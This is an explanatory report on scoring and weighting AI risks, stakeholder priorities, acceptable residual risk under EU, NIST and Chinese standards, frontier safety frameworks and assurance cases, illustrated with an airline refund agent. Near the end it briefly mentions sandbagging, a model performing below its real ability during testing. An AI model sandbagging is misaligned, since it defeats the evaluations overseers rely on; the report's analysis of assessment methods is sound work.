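If the overall score included safety as a fourth equal part, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability, an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of requests would have a safety score of 0.99. At 1,000 requests a day, that agent would cause ten catastrophes daily. Yet its overall score would be only 0.0025 lower than that of a perfectly safe agent, and an improvement of 0.01 in consistency would cancel the loss.

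Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in safety as breaking a hard constraint, which works like a floor. They also combine their two metrics for the similarity of an agent's actions into one before averaging, so that this quality does not count twice.

Raza and colleagues combine a profile with vetoes. The profile gives a separate band for each of eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. If at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety band drops to 0 and the assessors flag the agent as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions. If an agent waits for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact or irreversible actions, its oversight band cannot exceed 1.

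These vetoes apply only in extreme cases. An agent with 19% unsafe actions would not trigger the safety veto, and 19% counts as "adequate" on the framework's general scale for rates that should be low. A refund agent at that level could act unsafely in nearly one case in five. Raza and colleagues describe the thresholds as defaults and say that future work should adapt them to particular uses. An airline adopting the framework now would have to set much stricter limits of its own.

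### Objections to scoring

One objection is that arithmetic on verbal ratings has no clear meaning. The words "low", "medium" and "high" give an order, but do not show how far apart the levels are. Suppose system X has one high risk and one low risk, and system Y has two medium risks. The average depends on which numbers stand for the words:

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Average for X | Average for Y | Riskier system |
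|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 3, 10 | 5.5 | 3 | X |
| 1, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 | Y |

All three sets of numbers keep the ratings in the same order, so the ratings alone don't show which result is right. The worst-score rule avoids this problem, because X's highest risk is "high" and Y's is "medium" whichever numbers the assessor uses. The rule still depends on "high" meaning the same for a security risk as for a safety risk.

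Replacing the words with something countable does not always help. The 2024 comparison gives the example of measuring transparency by the length of a system's documentation, which shows little about whether doctors understand the system's limits. It concludes that assessors still need qualitative evidence for such properties.

Assessors also disagree about the ratings. In the trial of Huang, Halak and Kang's security framework, two people scoring the same evidence gave identical scores only 60% of the time. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that ratings tend to be too low. People often underestimate risks and stick to their first guess, and high ratings can delay a launch, which gives teams a reason to choose low ones.

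Murphy and Matthews propose basing the ratings on 64 observable factors, such as the sensitivity of the data or the number of past security incidents. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each relevant factor, so three factors give a 4 out of 5. This helps auditors see where a rating came from. Assessors must still decide which factors are relevant, and the rule counts each factor equally unless they adjust it. Murphy and Matthews say the method still needs testing in real organisations, so it is not yet known whether it makes assessors agree more often.

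The way they suggest combining the ratings, each from 1 to 5, also depends heavily on one judgement:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

If a hazard has the maximum ratings for likelihood and impact, and its controls are rated 4, the risk score is 5. If another assessor rates the same controls 5, the score is 0, which few real safeguards are good enough to justify.

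Risk matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix puts probabilities of 1–10% in one band and 10–100% in the next, and all losses between $100,000 and $1 million in a single band. A risk with a 9% chance of costing $900,000 has an expected loss of $81,000, and one with an 11% chance of costing $110,000 has an expected loss of $12,100. The matrix rates the second higher, although its expected loss is less than a sixth of the first's. Even within the lower-probability box, expected losses can range from $1,000 to $100,000.

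Leslie and colleagues acknowledge long-standing criticism of such matrices, including their poor resolution and inconsistent results. They reply that they tested their thresholds and set them cautiously, and that later consultation can correct a coarse first estimate. This is a reasonable defence of using a matrix to decide how closely to examine a project. It is much weaker if the airline uses the matrix to choose which of two risks to fix first, especially when it has the measurements to compare expected losses directly.

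### Domain-specific weights and full profiles

The 2024 comparison proposes separate weights for each kind of application. Experts in ethics, law and the relevant field would agree on a profile for, say, medical image analysis, stating how much each property matters. An assessor could depart from the profile but would have to explain why. Standards bodies would develop common lists of technical risks and tests for each type of model, so that the scores going into the formula were comparable.

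Setting weights for each domain would partly resolve a conflict that Piorkowski and colleagues describe between standard and customised assessments. Using the same weights for every system lets anyone compare two systems, but some of the weights will be inappropriate. For example, fairness between groups of people is irrelevant to a model that detects faults in manufactured parts, and attacks may matter less for a model behind a company's firewall. Scores fit better if each system has its own weights, but they are no longer comparable. Domain weights would allow an airline to compare refund agents with one another, though not with medical software. They would help little with a general-purpose model that has no stated application.

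Assessors can also publish every result alongside any overall score. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that people in different roles need different summaries. For example, a regulator wants to see which legal criteria a model meets, while the model's business owner wants to know how it affects revenue. They also warn that caveats tend to get lost as a score spreads, just as news reports often describe a candidate as ahead in the polls when the lead is within the margin of error.

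A full profile does not settle the choice between agents A and B, because A is better on performance and safety and B is better on reliability and security. A manager who looks at all eight scores and picks an agent is still weighing the properties, but nobody else can see how. Raza and colleagues accept that some decisions need a summary. Their framework has no default weights, so assessors must declare their own before scoring, record them with the evidence and justify them for the intended use. The framework refers to "decision policies" but does not specify what they should contain, so an organisation has to write its own rule for getting from a profile to a decision.

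Declaring the weights before seeing the scores matters most when the results are close. If the airline's operator saw the scores first, it could make B win instead of A by moving only 0.03 of weight from performance to security.

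## How different stakeholders weight the properties

Even if the airline declares its weights in advance, someone has to choose them. Different groups are likely to choose differently, as the operator and the customer did, partly because the same failure harms some groups more than others.

### What each group pays for and can see

Six groups have an interest in the refund agent:

| Group | Failures it pays for | What it can observe | Likely emphasis |
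|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Lost sales, theft of the model | Their own tests, but few of a customer's live cases | Performance, security of the model |
| Deployers, such as the airline | Wrong payments, complaints, staff time | Live results and costs | Performance, reliability, security against fraud |
| Users, such as a passenger claiming a refund | Wrong answers, wasted time | Their own cases | Reliability |
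| People affected without choosing the system, such as a companion on the same booking | Harm such as a lost flight | The outcome, often without knowing that AI was involved | Safety, a way to appeal |
| Regulators | Public blame after serious harm | Documents, incident reports | Safety, security |
| Insurers | Claims, up to the policy limit | Claims histories, answers on application forms | Rare, large losses |

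The last column is an inference from the two before it, and real groups may behave differently. Kolt (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, similarly argues that leading AI companies are under heavy pressure to outdo one another on performance and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their systems cause. If the refund agent cancels the wrong flight, the passenger pays for a hotel and the airline handles the complaint, while the vendor may never hear about it. A contract that made the vendor compensate the airline would give the vendor a reason to put more weight on safety.

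Liability can shift costs in this way only up to a limit. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once a possible harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm grows larger. A company worth $50 million would lose everything in a $200 million disaster and no more in a $2 billion one. An insurer's losses likewise stop at the policy limit. The proposed remedy is punitive damages when a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe.

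### What people say they want

Surveys give some direct evidence of stakeholders' priorities. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared a sample matched to the US census with AI practitioners and with crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Respondents chose the five most important of 12 values, rated some values in particular settings, and said which value should take priority when two conflicted. After removing inattentive respondents, the researchers had 516 members of the public and 140 practitioners.

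Safety was among the top five properties for 76% of the public, and performance, privacy and accountability were each in the top five for more than 60%. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this difference accounted for roughly a quarter of the gap on fairness.

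These answers can't be used to weight the four properties. The survey described a safe system as one that "performs reliably and safely", so respondents who favored safety may partly have been favoring reliability. Security was not on the list, and respondents did not have to weigh safety against performance. The practitioners were also a convenience sample, mostly people who answered a call on Twitter.

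Later studies of practitioners have produced conflicting results. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review, cites a 2023 study in which practitioners also ranked fairness and transparency highly, but studies from 2024 and 2025 in which they ranked reliability and safety above both. The 2024 and 2025 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers care mainly about performance. However, the review also reports that what practitioners say they value often differs from what they prioritise at work, partly because of the organisations they work for.

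An airline might ask a language model to suggest weights. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) put similar questions to several models, which rated performance the most important of seven values and safety the second least important. Overall, the models' priorities were closer to those of the practitioners in Jakesch and colleagues' study than to the public's.

The largest study of users is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, a version of the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. It asked about their hopes for AI and whether AI could develop in ways that went against those hopes or their values. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Malicious use, the concern closest to security, came up in 13.0% of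 interviews, and 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted.

The results fit the idea that users stress the failures they can see. In a separate analysis of the full interviews, 37% of people said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 79% of them had experienced it themselves. A much smaller share of those who feared losing work to AI had seen it happen.

The percentages don't measure how much each concern mattered to people, though. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and each counted equally, however strongly the person felt about it. Worry about jobs predicted a person's overall attitude to AI better than worry about unreliability did. The sample also left out people who had tried AI and given up on it, and Claude both conducted the interviews and sorted the answers.

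Anthropic's first Public Record survey (2026) produced a different list. The polling company YouGov showed 51,993 Americans, including people who do not use AI, a list of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64% of them, dependence on AI for thinking 56%, and misinformation 52%. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% put prioritising safety over growth among their top three choices. The two studies differ in sample, question and format, so comparing them can't show how much of the contrast comes from using AI.

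Welfare claimants have little choice about the system that decides their claims. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the US and UK to choose between a public servant and an AI program that decided faster but wrongly rejected more claims. In a representative US sample, 506 people answered for themselves, rating 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants were less willing than others to accept the AI in every combination, by 5.9 points on average. In a British study, the gap was 5.7 points.

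In a third study, respondents chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants put about half as much weight on speed as non-claimants did, but only 9% less weight on accuracy. Claimants were therefore less willing to accept errors in exchange for speed, even though they were the ones who would get their money sooner.

### Turning opinions into weights

The simplest way to find out how people weight the properties is to ask them to rank them. A ranking shows the order of the weights but not their sizes. Someone who ranks safety first, reliability second and performance third could have weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, or of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

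*Pairwise comparison* asks about two properties at a time, and can also ask by how much one matters more. Suppose a passenger representative says that safety counts three times as much as reliability, and reliability twice as much as performance. If performance gets 1 point, reliability gets 2 and safety gets 3 × 2 = 6. Dividing by the total of 9 gives the weights:

safety = 6/9 ≈ 0.67

reliability = 2/9 ≈ 0.22

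performance = 1/9 ≈ 0.11

A third comparison can check the first two. If the representative says that safety counts four times as much as performance, the answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply six times. The analytic hierarchy process, a common method, finds compromise weights. One version takes the geometric mean of each property's ratios, which here lowers safety's weight to about 0.63 and raises performance's to about 0.14. The compromise matches none of the three answers, so it is better to ask the representative first which answer they want to change.

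People often answer inconsistently even when they only have to choose between two values. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,789 US adults compared five values for AI, including safety and helpfulness, two at a time. Each of the ten pairs appeared twice, with the order reversed. On average, people made the same choice both times for about 79% of pairs. They took nine seconds longer on the pairs where they switched, which the paper interprets as a sign of near-indifference rather than carelessness.

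Both methods also have the problem that "three times as much" means little until people know the scales. *Stated trade-offs* avoid this by asking about concrete quantities, such as how many wrongly refused claims a passenger would accept to prevent one cancelled flight home. In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, and researchers calculate how much each feature affects the choices. For example, in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), applicants choose between two hiring systems, each of which may wrongly reject 10% or 30% of qualified people and may or may not let the AI decide alone.

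The answers still depend on how researchers present the choice. Dong and colleagues' American respondents would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for a decision one week sooner, and their British respondents would accept 5 points more. This gap may have arisen because respondents thought in proportions of the normal wait rather than in weeks. The normal wait was eight weeks in the American questions and four in the British ones. For each tenth of the wait saved, the two groups would accept almost the same increase, about 1.9 and 2 points.

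The weight people give to security can depend on which property they would have to give up for it. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 777 Americans considered automated decisions on prison sentences, mortgages, hiring and health insurance. When they had to choose between accuracy and security against manipulation, between 60% and 74% favoured accuracy, depending on the setting. One participant reasoned that a system nobody can manipulate is useless if its results are highly inaccurate. When the choice was between security and fairness, most people chose security in three of the four settings.

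Each question had about 100 respondents, so the smaller majorities are uncertain. Respondents also had to choose between extremes, with no neutral option. Their answers do not show whether they would give up one point of accuracy for a large gain in security, which is the kind of trade-off that the better defences against prompt injection offer.

### Combining the views of several groups

Once each group has its weights, the airline could average them, but that involves deciding how much each group's interests count. In the earlier comparison of two agents, agent A beats agent B only if the operator's weights make up more than about 88% of the average. Even giving groups equal shares depends on how the airline defines the groups. If the operator and the customers each get half, dividing customers into business and leisure travellers and giving each of the three groups a third raises the customers'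 share to two-thirds.

A government that counted every person's answer equally and followed the average would mostly be following people who are not subject to the system's decisions. Claimants made up about a fifth of Dong and colleagues' representative US sample, and their answer was 5.9 points lower than the non-claimants'. The overall average is therefore about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' answer but 4.7 points above the claimants'.

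Combining rankings is harder still, as this invented example shows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Performance | Reliability | Safety |
| Passengers | Reliability | Safety | Performance |
| Regulator | Safety | Performance | Reliability |

Two of the three groups rank performance above reliability, two rank reliability above safety, and two rank safety above performance. Majority voting therefore produces no consistent overall ranking, although each group's own ranking is consistent.

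Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, shows that this problem extends beyond majority voting. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule that meets three conditions can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking must put X above Y. The group's order of X and Y must depend only on how individuals order those two. No single person's ranking may always determine the group's.

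Arrow's theorem does not apply to averaging numerical weights, because the weights show how strongly each group prefers one property to another as well as how it ranks them. But averaging requires the numbers to mean the same thing for every group. Each group's weights add up to 1, so a group that would barely notice a failure has as much influence as one that could lose its income, unless the assessor adjusts for this. That adjustment is an ethical judgement that the assessor cannot derive from the survey data.

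### Harm that an average can hide

Some critics object to aggregation itself. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that risk analysis is concerned with populations rather than individuals and so tends to overlook individual differences. Analysts have often judged acceptable risk for an average person, typically an adult white man. Large benefits to society can then outweigh even immense harm to an individual, and harms that are easy to count tend to take precedence over rights violations that are harder to count. Kaminski also warns that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones, a criticism that applies to an unexplained set of weights.

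Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 21% of valid claims from the 5% of passengers who attach medical documents, and 1% from everyone else. The overall error rate is 2%. An update then raises the rate for passengers with medical documents to 25% and halves the rate for everyone else to 0.5%. The overall rate falls to about 1.7%, although the agent now makes more errors on the group it already served worst.

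Assessors can answer much of this objection by reporting results for each group separately and setting a minimum standard that every group's results must meet. If the airline allowed no more than 3% wrongful refusals in any group, neither version would pass. This works only for groups that somebody thought to measure, and results for small groups are uncertain. If a test of 1,000 valid claims includes 50 with medical documents, a measured wrongful refusal rate of 21% for those 50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 32%.

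A floor of this kind still permits some wrongful refusals, and a good average for the group does not help the passenger who is wrongly refused. Lu (2024), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, therefore proposes individual rights over AI systems alongside assessments, which often focus on groups. An appeal can correct a particular decision, but people may not regard the right to appeal as a substitute for accuracy. When Dong and colleagues told some of their British respondents that claimants could ask for redress, willingness to accept the AI did not change significantly.

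### Who takes part in assessments

Most assessment frameworks have involved a narrow set of people. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations, collected in November 2022. In all of them, people who set or enforce AI policies assess the work of development teams. Ten frameworks named their intended participants, but only three of the 16 covered the people who buy AI systems. Only the Dutch government's framework clearly stated who should answer the questions at each stage.

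Xia and colleagues asked who conducts assessments and whose work they examine, so their results show little about the role of passengers or benefit claimants. One indirect sign of the role of affected people is that only five of the 11 frameworks that stated principles included contestability, which is the ability of those people to challenge a decision.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that many existing tools treat end-users as an afterthought. Their framework gives outside assessors interview questions for each stakeholder group, from an organisation's leaders and developers to end-users and affected communities. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They regard the results as early evidence that the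 framework is usable and can find problems. Interviewing a group does not by itself determine how much weight its views get in the final judgement.

Surveying other people in place of those affected is cheaper and sometimes works. Jakesch and colleagues found that crowdworkers had similar priorities to the general public. But Dong and colleagues found that people who weren't claiming benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI, by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though the British study paid people for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits in the past made no detectable difference. An airline that wants to know how much a lost flight home matters would do better to ask passengers who have lost one.

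## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The airline's refund agent will still harm some passengers, however carefully the airline chooses its weights and safeguards. In the earlier hazard analysis, asking passengers to confirm each cancellation cut wrongly cancelled flights from about 73 a year to about four. Those four are part of the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after mitigation. Someone has to decide whether this risk is low enough for the airline to use the agent.

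### Three tests of acceptability

The simplest test is a fixed limit. If the airline allows at most five wrongly cancelled flights a year, the agent passes with four. A limit set in advance is easy to check and hard to reinterpret once the results are in. But once the airline meets its limit, the test gives it no reason to reduce the risk further, even if another safeguard would cost almost nothing.

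Another test is whether the airline has reduced the risk as far as practicable. British safety law calls this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Suppose each lost flight costs a passenger $1,000. A text message before every cancellation would cost the airline $2,000 a year and prevent three of the four losses, so the airline should add it. Paying clerks $150,000 a year to prevent the fourth would cost grossly more than the loss, so the test wouldn't require it. On its own, this test could permit a very large risk that is expensive to reduce, so British regulators also set an upper limit on risk.

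The remaining test weighs the risk against the benefits. The agent might pay thousands of passengers within minutes instead of weeks, and clerks working without it might cancel the wrong booking ten times a year. Using the agent could then be better overall, despite four lost flights. But the passengers who gain are not the ones who lose their flights, which is Kaminski's objection to aggregation.

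The three tests can give different results. Before the airline adds the text message, its agent meets the fixed limit and may well pass the benefit test, but it fails the test of practicable reduction.

### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. Manufacturers must also reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. For example, the regulation does not require a manufacturer to eliminate false alarms from breast-screening software by making it flag nothing, because the software would then find no cancers.

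The AI Act borrows some of this wording but doesn't include the weighing of risks against benefits. Both laws require the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to be judged acceptable. The final text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page doesn't mention benefits. It requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Providers must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand, so the Act relies partly on fixed limits.

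Read literally, "technically feasible" is stricter than "reasonably practicable" because it makes no allowance for cost. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* instead links acceptable residual risk to ALARP and to proportionality, the principle that burdens should fit the risk. Article 9 partly supports that reading because it covers only risks that providers may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. The article does not mention benefits. It therefore does not forbid a provider from considering them, but the provider cannot cite it as permission to accept a serious risk because the system is useful.

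Article 15 is no more precise about performance and security. It requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout a system's life. It gives no figures, but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Under Article 9, providers must consider how the requirements interact and find "an appropriate balance". A provider whose security filter lowers accuracy therefore has to weigh the two, but the Act does not specify how much accuracy may be given up for the extra security.

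### The postponed dates and the missing standards

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives recruitment and credit scoring as examples of standalone uses, and medical devices, toys and machinery as examples of products. The airline's refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but software that screened its job applicants would be a standalone high-risk system.

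The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the supporting standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Lawmakers dropped a proposal to make the deadlines depend on when the standards were finished, so the dates will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

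CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from two of Europe's standards bodies, is the most relevant standard for residual risk. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate procedures for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Companies that follow the standard will have documented reasons for their limits, but some could set much looser limits than others.

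The German public consultation on the draft ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). An exceptional fast track, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), may shorten the remaining work. It allows a standard with a positive consultation result to skip the formal vote, and the drafters then deal with comments in the next version. If the risk management standard takes that route, objections to its treatment of acceptability will not change the first edition. The companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, did go to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. Its catalogue entry at that stage listed it as neither published nor harmonised.

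### NIST's four stages and China's four grades

NIST also leaves the decision to the organisation that uses the system. Its draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), appeared in August and was open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Organisations use the framework to build their own assessments from "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the qualities they want to measure.

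Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. Applied to the refund agent, they might look like this:

- **Articulate and organize:** The airline states that it wants to know whether the agent can cancel bookings without a clerk.
- **Define and construct:** It chooses what to measure and designs the tests, including a replay of the messages from a day of storms.
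- **Apply and measure:** It runs the tests and collects the results.
- **Synthesize and interrogate:** It asks what decision the results support and what they leave uncertain.

The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. It warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when people make it a target. Marks therefore wants managers to ask what an evaluation left untested, because a "pass" may not show this. Having no standard list suits a field with very different systems, but it also means an airline that has already decided to launch can choose objectives its agent will meet, and the four stages alone won't prevent this.

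China's standard YD/T 7173-2026, in force since 1 November 2026, gives organisations more structure. 宋 (2026) reports in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* that a government research institute wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and technology companies. Under the standard, developers and users of AI systems identify risks from a checklist and grade each one as severe, high, medium or low. Minor financial or reputational damage to an organisation is graded low, while a shutdown of its key business, a leak of critical data or serious damage to its property is graded severe.

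The standard treats acceptability as a further judgement. It calls unacceptable risks "hidden dangers" and sorts them into major, moderate and general, which helps an organisation decide what to fix first. 宋's examples of the lowest and highest grades concern harm to organisations. If the airline used only those examples, a cancelled flight home would rank as low because it does the airline little damage, however much it harms the passenger.

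### Risk limits at frontier AI companies

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models set their own limits in published policies called *frontier safety frameworks*. These mainly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A well-built framework starts from a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. It then sets a measurable threshold for dangerous ability and another for how effective a model's safeguards must be once the model reaches the first. If the safeguards fall short, the company stops development or deployment until they improve.

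Suppose a company accepts at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model enables a cyberattack costing $1 billion. Tests and expert estimates suggest that the chance would be 5% without safeguards. The safeguards then have to prevent at least 98% of such attacks, because 5% × 0.02 = 0.1%. If the company had not stated its limit, an outsider who learned that the safeguards prevent 90% of attacks could not tell whether the company considered that enough.

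In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues, mostly from the organisation SaferAI, evaluated the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and two others reviewed the scores. The criteria have different weights, but the four groups they belong to count equally. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

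| Area | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rule. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that frameworks often don't explain why a company chose a threshold or how test results relate to the likelihood and severity of harm.

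Judging a young field by aviation's standards may seem unfair, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The 54% peer ceiling partly answers this objection, because every commitment behind it already appears in some company's framework.

The scores measure commitments on paper, though, so a company could score badly despite good unpublished practices, or score well while ignoring its own promises. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if that threshold is far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

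Some of these promises now have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

### Why requirements rise with autonomy

The same success rate can be acceptable in one role and unacceptable in another. Suppose the agent decides 90% of refund requests correctly and the airline can tolerate five uncorrected errors per 1,000 requests. If the agent only drafts decisions and a clerk catches 95% of its mistakes, 100 errors become five. If it acts alone, all 100 reach passengers. The success rate it needs is:

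required success rate = 1 − (tolerable rate of uncorrected errors / share of errors that checks miss)

| How the airline uses the agent | Errors that checks miss | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk reviews every draft carefully | 5% | 90% |
| A clerk approves drafts after a quick look | 50% | 99% |
| The agent acts alone | 100% | 99.5% |

The situation in the middle row can arise without anyone planning it. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions, especially after a long run of good ones. If the clerk stops reading carefully, the requirement rises from 90% to 99% even though the agent hasn't changed. The airline can measure how carefully the clerk is checking by adding known errors to the drafts and counting how many the clerk catches.

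Autonomous agents also tend to take more steps before anyone looks at the result. If a task has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete the task only about 35% of the time. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99% of steps.

The tolerable error rate depends on whether the airline can undo the damage. It might let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 on its own but require a clerk to approve every cancellation. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, such as extracting information from work orders, and blocking irreversible actions until field use has shown that the controls work. For systems that modify themselves, they recommend treating each change as a new version that needs independent testing and having a person confirm any consequential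 change.

### Assurance cases and when they expire

An *assurance case* is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. It is often called a safety case when the claim is that the system's risk is acceptable. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers write a version for reliability before giving a system more autonomy. It covers the system's function, operating envelope, definition of failure, metrics, tests, monitoring and limits.

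Suppose the airline wants to show that its agent will wrongly cancel no more than five flights a year. Its case might rest on three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Changes that make the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to cancel the wrong booking at most 75 times a year | Test results and live records, with the number of requests | A new model or instructions, a different fare table, many more requests |
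| Passengers stop at least 19 in 20 of these attempts | A trial of the confirmation step with real passengers | A redesigned screen, or passengers who start clicking without reading |
| The agent cannot cancel a flight without the confirmation step | Inspection of the booking software and the agent's permissions | A new tool, wider permissions, an update to the booking software |

Together, the claims imply at most 75 × 1/20 = 3.75 lost flights a year, which is within the limit. Setting out the argument also shows that its weakest part is the evidence from the trial. If passengers stopped 95 of 100 wrong cancellations in the trial, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 91%. At that rate, about seven passengers a year would lose their flights, so the airline needs a larger trial.

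The table also shows what to retest. If the vendor updates the model and wrong attempts double to 150 a year, the expected number of lost flights rises to 7.5, even though the confirmation step works as well as before. The airline has to repeat the agent's tests, but not necessarily the passenger trial. Changes in data also require retesting, including changes to the documents an agent looks up while it works. Evidence about security can become outdated even when nothing in the system changes, because attackers find new methods.

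According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier models typically argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm anyway, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. A more capable version of the model can quickly invalidate the first argument, which also fails if the model performed below its real ability during testing, known as sandbagging.

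### What third-party assessors add

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go ahead, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. Outside assessors have less at stake. They can also check whether a company does what it promises in its documents, which the scores for frontier frameworks could not show.

In the framework that Kim and colleagues developed, assessors add data, code and documents to their interviews, and rate both how the organisation built the system and how well it turned out. They then give the system one of four grades:

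1. The assessors did not have enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of basic industry expectations.
3. It meets those expectations, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice.

Giving inadequate access its own grade prevents a company from getting a clean result by withholding access. But the other grades compare a system with industry practice, and a system that follows best practice may still be too dangerous to use.

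Early testing found problems that a benchmark would have missed. Interviews with four employees about the document-tagging tool revealed that managers had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was feasible. The developers had barely consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The company never deployed the tool. One of the seven people interviewed about the housing system, an end-user, said they had no way to find out how the model affected the people it was meant to help.

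This evidence is encouraging but limited. The tagging tool had already been withdrawn, so the assessment came too late to prevent the failure. The researchers did not collect either system's data or performance records, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the ratings of results. They interviewed nobody seeking housing. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether a company's own reviewers would have found the same problems. Part of the funding came from a research centre sponsored by PwC, a firm that sells assurance services.

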